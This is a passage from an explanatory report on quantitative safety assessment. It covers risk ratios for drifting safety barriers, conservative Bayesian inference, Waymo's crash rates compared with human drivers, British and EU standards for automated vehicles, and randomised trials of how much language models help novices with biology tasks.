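(0.0667 × 0.2857) / (0.05 × 0.25) = 1.52

The full model gives 1.49. One would expect this small gap if about 6% of the original risk came from other causes that stayed the same, such as a controller malfunction.

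The approved figures imply a third factor of around 0.0013. It is the hardest of the three to check, because the remaining barriers would fail together in only about one of every 800 cases where the first two lines of defence had already failed. An error in it would not change the ratio, which depends only on the other two factors. Those concern events frequent enough to count in ordinary operation.

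However, the remaining barriers cancel only if they are unchanged, and practical drift typically affects several barriers at once. If the operator had relaxed the braking first and nobody had recorded how well the brakes performed, the ratio would have stayed at 1.52 while the true risk was 15 times the baseline. Separate barriers can also weaken for the same reason. Heavier rain may obscure the markings and lengthen the braking distance, which raises both the first and third factors. The ratio is a reliable warning only if the operator measures every barrier that might have changed.

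### What four failures in ten can show

The ratio of 1.49 has no margin of error. Denney and Pai represent the uncertainty in each input with a distribution, but their prototype software passes only the means through the risk model. They plan to use the full distributions.

The uncertainty is large. The 95% credible interval for the failover's integrity is about 0.59 to 0.88 before the ten operations and about 0.57 to 0.84 afterwards, so the two ranges almost coincide.

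A barrier that still had its approved integrity of 0.75 would fail at least four times in ten operations 22% of the time. Denney and Pai derive a warning threshold of at most two failures in ten operations for this barrier. An unchanged barrier would exceed that threshold 47% of the time, so an operator who investigated every breach would investigate many false alarms.

The evidence on the runway markings is much stronger. If they are obscured in 5% of operations, the chance of four or more such cases in ten is about 1 in 1,000. The ratio of 1.52 is the product of two ratios, 1.33 for the markings and 1.14 for the barrier. Most of the increase therefore comes from the estimate of how often the markings are obscured, although the example is meant to illustrate the operator's change to the barrier. Denney and Pai distinguish practical drift, which arises within the system, from drift in its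 surroundings. The overall ratio combines the two, so an operator needs to look at the separate ratios before deciding what to fix.

Updating also delays the warning, because the method pools the new operations with the old tests as if the operator had not just altered the barrier. The new data alone put the failure rate at 4 in 10, which is 1.6 times the old rate. Pooling with 32 earlier tests reduces that factor to 1.14, and pooling with 320 tests that had the same failure rate would reduce it to 1.02. The more thoroughly the developer tested the barrier, the longer its deterioration would go unnoticed. An operator could avoid this by comparing only recent data with the baseline, but the comparison would have more random error.

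The counts have a further problem, because Denney and Pai obtain the number of successful disengagements by subtracting the failures from the number of operations. The six operations without a failure therefore count as six successes, but the failover can only succeed when it is needed. If the markings were obscured in only four of the ten operations, the failover failed every time it was needed. If they were obscured in all ten, the estimate for the markings should have counted ten new cases instead of four. The two-factor calculation gives a ratio of 1.8 under the first reading and 2.2 under the second. To know which is right, an operator would need a log of every time the failover was needed.

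In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine a similar gap in records of automated driving. Their example is a safety monitor that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not in which way. They find that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be cautious.

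### The approved level and the target

A ratio of 1 means the estimated risk is the same as at approval. It is not evidence that the approved risk was low enough or that the original estimate was correct.

Denney and Pai's own figures illustrate this. They give 10⁻⁶ overruns per taxi operation as an example of a target level of safety, and assume that the approved baseline meets the target. But the baseline's overrun rate is 1.60 × 10⁻⁵, 16 times the target.

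The target covers all taxi operations but the baseline covers only the dusk scenario, so the comparison needs an adjustment. If the scenario accounts for a tenth of all operations, Denney and Pai would allow one overrun in 10⁵ dusk operations. The baseline exceeds this limit too, by a factor of 1.6. The limit is also generous, because one overrun in 10⁵ dusk operations already amounts to one in a million operations of all kinds, so the total would meet the target only if the other nine-tenths were free of risk.

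Denney and Pai describe the numbers as illustrative, and the mismatch has no bearing on any real aircraft, but it shows that a drift measure can start at a reassuring 1 when the system is over its limit from the first day. They also define a more general ratio, which divides by the safety target instead of the baseline. With the scenario's limit of 10⁻⁵, that ratio would be 1.6 at approval, 2.4 after the first change and 24 after the second.

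The ratio to the target would give an earlier warning here, but the uncertain third factor does not cancel out of it. If the remaining barriers are ten times worse than assumed, the correct ratio at approval is 16. This ratio is an absolute estimate expressed in units of the target, so all the doubts about absolute estimates apply to it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Anyone who needs to know whether the approved level is met has to make an absolute claim. Denney and Pai mention conservative Bayesian inference as a way to do this, but they have not yet tried it in their framework.

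An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a complete distribution for the unknown accident probability. Engineers rarely know enough to specify one, so they often choose a convenient one. Denney and Pai chose beta distributions partly because they make the calculations easy. When accidents are rare, the choice of distribution can determine the result. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a talk that Denney and Pai cite, Strigini (2021) complains that engineers "are asked to pretend they know more than they do".

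Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the accident probability is at most 1 in 10,000". Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, work out the least favourable curve for a belief of this form. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the accident probability is at most ε, and suppose the assessor wants to claim that it is at most p, a less demanding bound. If the system has completed n operations without an accident, the worst case has only two possible values. The probability is exactly ε with confidence θ, and otherwise just above p. The first is the worst value that fits the belief. The second breaks the claim by so little that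 the accident-free record does as little as possible to rule it out. By Bayes' rule, the confidence in the claim is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Take θ = 0.9, ε = 1 in 10,000 and p = 1 in 1,000. After 830 operations without an accident:

- A system with an accident probability of 1 in 10,000 would have had a 92% chance of such a record, which gives 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828.
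- A system just above 1 in 1,000 would have had a 44% chance, which gives 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044.

The assessor's confidence that the probability is at most 1 in 1,000 is therefore at least 0.828/(0.828 + 0.044), or 95%. The number of operations required depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that the accident probability is at most 1 in 10,000 | Accident-free operations needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
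|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,300 |
| 10% | 5,700 |
| No prior belief (classical 3/n bound) | 3,000 |

A strong belief reduces the work to less than a third of the classical figure, while a weak one raises it to nearly double that figure. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of confidence do not mean quite the same thing, but people use both to make the same decisions.

No number of operations will support a bound below ε. The assessor has given no reason to think the probability is lower than 1 in 10,000, so the worst-case analysis assumes it is not. To claim the scenario's limit of 1 in 100,000, the assessor could start with 90% confidence in 1 in a million, but would then need 83,000 accident-free operations at dusk on a wet runway, and Denney and Pai's example has only ten.

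No single cautious curve suits every case, either. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. For instance, once an accident has occurred, the two values above may no longer be the least favourable.

### How far an accident-free record reaches

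An operator deciding whether to continue operating a system for another year may not need a bound on the accident probability. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask how likely the system is to complete a given amount of future operation without a mishap. In the simplest version, the assessor has some confidence that the design contains no dangerous fault and so would never cause a mishap.

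If the aircraft has had no mishap so far and we were 90% confident beforehand that its design was faultless, the chance of no mishap over the next five times as much operation is at least 94%. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability of a fault that had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far but has only a 16% chance of staying hidden in the coming period. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts out ignorant gives only a one-in-six chance of no mishap over the same period, and the difference comes entirely from the prior belief.

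Past operation adds less to that belief as the forecast gets longer. To have 95% confidence in as much further operation as there has already been, the assessor must start with 82% confidence in a faultless design. For a hundred times as much, the assessor must start with almost 95%. A growing fleet also reaches the end of the forecast sooner. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the fleet completes a further five times its past operation in only about one and a half times the past calendar time.

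Bishop and colleagues propose that operators use such forecasts to expand a fleet in stages, so that each accident-free stage provides evidence for the next. They do not expect much confidence that a neural network in complex surroundings has zero probability of failure, and they extend the method to cover the belief that this probability is very small.

### Evidence from before a change

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, as Strigini acknowledges. An operator who relaxes a barrier breaks this assumption. Part of the accident-free record then comes from an earlier and probably safer system, so using the full record would exaggerate the safety of the present one.

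*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends the approach to changes that are probably harmless. It uses the example of an automated vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue through spring and summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the probability of failure per driving scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season. The assessor is also 90% confident that this probability is no higher in summer than in winter, because fewer summer scenarios involve rain, darkness or glare. The second belief is purely relative, and the assessor can support it with weather and traffic statistics without knowing either failure probability.

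The relative belief lets some of the winter evidence count towards a summer claim. In the paper's calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Each further winter scenario adds less, because winter driving can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse.

The paper keeps the vehicle unchanged and leaves software updates to future work. The method offers little when a barrier is relaxed, because the operator then has good reason to think the new system is worse than the old one.

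Denney and Pai's approach is not yet proven in service. They tested the calculations on invented figures and built a preliminary version of the software. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) applies the wider idea of updating a safety case with operating data to robots that work alongside people, and reports that practical applications are still rare.

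## Automated cars compared with human drivers

Denney and Pai had to invent an operating record for their self-taxiing aircraft, but driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and human drivers provide a baseline with a long statistical record. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6.7 million police-reported crashes, and that the rate of fatal crashes has been 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. Less serious crashes are frequent enough that researchers can calculate a risk ratio from crash counts for both automated cars and human drivers, without any simulation. People already live with the risk from human drivers, so the practical question is whether automated cars are safer.

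### The 275 million miles

In 2016, test driving seemed too slow to establish whether automated cars were safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They concluded that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

Their baseline, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n bound, a fleet that wants to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher must drive

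3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years.

Showing that the machine is better takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for an improvement of 20%. Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance, and a machine 20% safer would cause about 44. The typical random error on a count of 44 is 6.6, so the gap of 11 deaths is just large enough for 95% confidence that the machine is safer by any amount. A machine that really was 20% safer would reach that confidence only about half the time, because its count is about as likely to be above 44 as below.

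A large improvement can be detected much sooner. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would average one death in 460 million miles. To show that it is no worse than human drivers, a fleet needs about 435 million miles if it has had one death and about 580 million if it has had two.

### Waymo's crash data

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area by the end of June 2026. This is slightly less than the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

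Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers and updates it regularly. The risk ratio is

(Waymo vehicles in crashes / Waymo miles) / (human-driven vehicles in crashes / human miles)

The numerator comes from the crash reports that operators of automated cars must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For the denominator, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where the company operates. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, which excludes freeways. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police.

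The last step adjusts for where in the city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their city-wide average is then 2.8 per million miles. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, the right benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. Using the city-wide average would make Waymo look 1.7 times as dangerous, compared with human drivers, as it is.

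The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's percentages. The intervals follow from those counts if the human benchmark is treated as exact.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.18 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.15 |

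Treating the benchmark as exact makes little difference, because nearly all the random error comes from Waymo's smaller counts. Waymo checked this in an earlier comparison by varying the number of human miles, and found that the interval hardly changed above 100 million.

The ratio for injury crashes has been stable. At 7.1 million miles, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes, or a ratio of 0.20. The distance has since grown almost fortyfold, and the ratio is now 0.18. The ratio for serious crashes has changed more. It was 0.15 at 56.7 million miles, in the data used in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), another peer-reviewed Waymo study. The current ratio is based on only 3 crashes, so one more would raise it by a third.

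Small counts also make some of the city results look stronger than they are. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes in Los Angeles and about 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having no serious crashes in Los Angeles, but a 15% chance in Atlanta.

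### The missing ratio for deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate ratio for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would have caused about 3 deaths over Waymo's distance. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved.

Even a record without deaths would therefore only just show that Waymo was no worse than human drivers, and there has been at least one death. An Arizona news report, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. An oncoming car then hit the rider, who died. Waymo's comparison and the human benchmark both include crashes regardless of who was at fault. One death against the 3 expected at the human rate would give a ratio of about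 0.3 with an interval from 0.01 to 1.9, which is compatible with anything from almost no deaths to almost twice the human rate.

That could change fairly soon. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so at this pace its total mileage would double in about 16 months. If its fatality rate is a fifth of the human rate, a few more years of driving should show it.

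In the meantime, Waymo relies on simulation, as the engineers of TCAS did. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated a Waymo car in place of one of the vehicles. The simulated car avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of collisions when it replaced the other driver.

These simulations can estimate unresolved risk but not induced risk. They use a sample of fatal crashes involving human drivers, which, unlike the encounter models for TCAS, leaves out situations that human drivers handle safely but an automated car does not.

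### Independent checks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in about 50 million driverless miles there were 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32, and the count of 64 implies an interval of about 0.24 to 0.40.

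For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, very close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little at the time.

IIHS used its own methods to classify the crashes, but companies had written the crash reports and Waymo had supplied the mileage. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but nobody outside those companies can turn these counts into rates. The ratios above therefore apply only to Waymo's cars, not to automated driving in general.

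Insurance claims provide another check, because people have a financial reason to report damage whoever was driving. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results:

| Baseline | Ratio for property damage claims | Ratio for injury claims |
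|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Recent human-driven models | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Newer cars have better safety equipment, so part of Waymo's advantage over the average car could come from the vehicle rather than its driving software. The second row suggests this part is small.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, which does not require mileage. It can therefore include every company that reports crashes, but it cannot establish crash rates, and one kind of crash can make up a larger share even when its rate is lower. For example, front-to-rear collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the human benchmark, although Waymo has about half as many of them as human drivers over the same distance (88 against 169). Their share is high because the difference in injury crashes at intersections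 is much larger (15 against 404).

### What could bias the ratio

The intervals reflect only random error. A poorly matched benchmark could shift the whole interval, but human drivers' true injury rate would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

Unreported crashes are the most obvious difficulty. Until 2025, operators of automated cars had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers often fail to report much more serious damage. IIHS estimates that about half of all human crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's figures correct for this. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would drop from 1,024 to about 700, and the ratio would rise from 0.18 to 0.26. The correction is based on a national estimate, and the true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities.

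Waymo does not adjust the human crash counts for underreporting when it compares serious-injury and airbag-deployment crashes. If the police also miss some of these crashes, the true ratios of Waymo's crash rates to those of human drivers are lower than the published ones.

IIHS instead removed automated cars' minor crashes from the comparison. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, its researchers judged 22% serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them. But people do not always report such crashes. If a third of comparable human crashes are missing from police records, IIHS's ratio of automated to human crash rates should be 0.21 rather than 0.32.

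A simpler mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes, while national statistics often count each collision once, even though a collision involves 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Dividing Waymo's rate by the crash rate gives a ratio nearly twice as high as it should be.

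Crash rates depend heavily on where people drive. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would not be a useful benchmark for either city. Adjusting for location removes only some of the differences. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo cannot adjust for this because the human mileage data are annual averages. Its cities get hardly any snow, so the comparison does not cover driving in snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A regulator cannot use a ratio measured on those roads to predict how the same car would perform on a rural road in winter.

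Jacobs reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo favours slow streets, in which case some of its advantage comes from its choice of route, or that it drives on the same streets as everyone else and is especially good at avoiding crashes on the faster ones. A larger share of its crashes than of human drivers' crashes also happen in the dark, which could mean that it drives more at night or drives worse at night. Answering either question would require mileage data by street and hour.

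Waymo also pools all its driverless miles, although its software and hardware have changed. The newest version may be better or worse than the average, and splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Most of the miles are recent, which limits the problem.

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. As an invented example, suppose such drivers account for a tenth of all miles and crash eight times as often as the rest. If attentive drivers have a crash rate of r, the average is

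0.9 × r + 0.1 × 8r = 1.7r

A ratio of 0.18 to the average driver is then a ratio of 0.31 to an attentive one. Nobody can do this calculation with real numbers, because police records show how many drunk drivers crashed, but no one knows how many miles drunk drivers drove. Waymo does compare its cars in simulations with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. The average driver is the right baseline for measuring the effect of robotaxis on today's roads, since robotaxis replace drivers of every kind, but it is too lenient for judging whether a machine drives as well as we expect a good driver to.

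The weakest inference is from injuries to deaths. An 82% fall in injury crashes does not imply an equal fall in deaths, because the overall ratio depends on the mix of crash types, and fatal crashes have a different mix from minor ones. Waymo's ratio is 0.04 for injury crashes at intersections but 0.52 for front-to-rear collisions. Waymo argues that its cars avoid the main causes of fatal crashes, which are speeding, impaired or distracted driving and unbelted passengers. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from these causes.

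The injury ratio of 0.18 does not rule out deaths of a new kind. If the software had a fault that killed someone once in 100 million miles, the fault would add about 3 crashes to the 183 with injuries over Waymo's distance, and the ratio would stay at 0.18. Yet the fault alone would cause nearly as many deaths per mile as human drivers do.

### Fewer harms or no unreasonable risk

Regulators and engineers disagree about how much a good ratio should count when deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road. One view is that automated cars only need to injure and kill fewer people than human drivers would, a standard called a positive risk balance.

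The argument for allowing automated cars on the road once they are safer than human drivers, even if they are far from perfect, is that waiting leads to more deaths. If human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year on certain roads and automated cars would kill 900, each year of delay means 100 more deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that cars allowed on the road early might improve faster. It acknowledges that a crash by an immature system could cause a public backlash, which could stop the industry and the safety gains.

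The other view is that a lower total is not enough, because it can hide new kinds of failure or a shift of harm from some people to others. Suppose a machine reduces injuries on some roads from 100 to 60 a year but doubles injuries to cyclists, from 10 to 20. The balance is clearly positive, but only because the gains to everyone else outweigh the added harm to cyclists. People who hold this view ask for the absence of unreasonable risk. The developer has to identify the ways the vehicle could cause harm, set a criterion for each, and show before release that the vehicle meets it.

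Waymo's data show no sign of such a shift among the groups it reports. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. But these groups are broad, so a weakness in detecting wheelchair users, for example, could easily go unnoticed.

Waymo keeps the two standards separate. It presents its crash statistics as evidence of a safety benefit and says they are not meant to establish what is "safe enough". For that it relies on a safety case, which has to show the absence of unreasonable risk before each release. This separation is sensible, since the statistics are available only after the cars have driven the miles. But "unreasonable" still has to be defined, and lawmakers have mostly done so by comparing the machine with a human driver.

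### The British and European rules

The British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Act's section *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires these principles to aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would be without automated vehicles. The first aim sets a minimum for the vehicles themselves, and the second is close to a positive risk balance.

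The wording followed a long debate. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to require only a level of safety equivalent to careful and competent driving. It argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that requiring one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

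The draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, and set no maximum crash rate. This avoids the need for mileage data on careful drivers, which is lacking, and an examiner can check behaviour before a vehicle has driven far. But the government assumes that vehicles which behave this way will collectively be as safe as careful drivers and will make the roads safer. That assumption will have to be tested against crash data once the vehicles are in use, and the Act requires the government to assess their performance every year. The consultation closed in September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

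The second British aim concerns total harm, so meeting it also depends on how far people travel. Waymo writes that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised the total distance driven by over 80%. That condition is wrong because, at a ratio of 0.18, replacing one human-driven mile removes as much risk as 4.6 extra robotaxi miles add, so crashes could fall even if total distance rose by much more than 80%. But if passengers would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxi replaces no driving and every mile adds risk.

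The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) calls a risk unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Read literally, this requires little more than that overall risk not increase. The hypothetical machine that doubled cyclists' injuries would meet this requirement because it reduced the overall risk.

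Other, stricter provisions require the car to protect the lives of people outside it at least as much as those of its occupants, and forbid it to weigh people by personal characteristics when a choice between them is unavoidable. The manufacturer must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art.

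| | British Act and draft principles | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Careful and competent drivers, and British roads without automated vehicles | A manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations |
| Main evidence before approval | Behaviour in tests | Safety documentation and tests in traffic scenarios |
| Who sets the criteria | The government | The manufacturer, subject to assessment by the approval authority |

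People often quote 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion under the EU regulation, which leaves the choice of criteria to the manufacturer. This would be fairly demanding, since the American human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles per hour. To demonstrate 10⁻⁷ directly, a fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at that speed, nearly three times as far as Waymo has driven.

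The EU also limits exposure. Since 2022 it has allowed fully automated vehicles onto the market under a small-series scheme, with no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle. The cap keeps the total harm small even if the ratio is worse than expected. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting the cap, starting with self-parking cars, and leaves the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged. Besides comparing self-parking cars with human drivers, the rules limit them to 30 km/h and require them to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path, which is realistic in a car park because a slow car can nearly always stop.

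## Trials that measure what an AI system adds to people's abilities

AI developers have no record comparable to Waymo's crash counts for the misuse they fear most, which is someone building a biological weapon with the help of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). Successful biological attacks are very rare, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, and people with the motive seldom have the expertise and resources. There are too few cases to work out how likely an AI-assisted attack is in a given year.

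Some researchers try to estimate the absolute risk anyway. Wisakanto, Rogero and M. (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt the method used for nuclear plants and ask assessors to put each path to harm into a band of likelihood and severity. Several developers measure something narrower. In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with an AI system and another group has only the internet, and researchers compare the results. (Whether the internet without AI is still the right baseline is a separate question.)

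The reasoning resembles the one for aircraft encounters:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success per attempt × harm per success

If AI changes only the chance of success, the other two factors cancel, and the ratio of expected harm with AI to expected harm without it equals the ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it. Because the ratio compares successes, a value above 1 means the AI system helped.

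### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and 76 without. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day on five tasks with low-risk materials. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

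The internet group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums, but the organisers blocked AI tools. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus. Four people did so with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%):

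risk ratio = (4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

With only 4 and 5 successes in the two groups, the usual formula gives a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.21 to 2.9. Hong and colleagues use a method better suited to small groups and get 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

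The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is more informative about the absolute success rate than about the ratio. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval. But 4 successes among 77 people are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%, so the forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors considers this baseline for novices a main benefit of the trial because experts had disagreed about it.

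People succeeded at single tasks more often, so the counts are larger. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

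The figure of 1.42 applies to one task. The same model estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, well below the 2.9 that would result from three steps at 1.42 each. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the group that ran the trial, gives success rates of 16% with AI and 18% without for one of the three, so the benefit was uneven across tasks.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

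### Why the ratio depends on the task and the users

A trial's result depends on both the AI system and how people use it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' transcripts by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

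More training in using AI could therefore change the ratio, as could better models. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, people who run uplift studies often find that participants use AI less than expected, though some find that participants rely on it too much. According to METR's account, developers launched four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. The trial measured what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

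The ratio is much higher for computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, and some were identical, yet the ratio was about three times the 1.42 for a typical laboratory task.

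Differences in scoring and participants may explain some of the gap, but differences between the tasks probably explain much of it. A model can answer a written question by itself, while a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the answer by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. An assessor who had seen only the on-screen trial would have greatly overestimated the effect on laboratory work.

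*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot trial, argues that researchers should stop testing statistically whether uplift occurred, because the groups are small and the results are so sensitive to circumstances. It recommends that they instead describe in detail how AI changes the way people work. Such a description can help explain a ratio, but a developer about to release a model still has to decide which safeguards the model needs.

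### How developers have used the results

Anthropic ran a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and reported it in the model's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

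| | Average score | Ratio to the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

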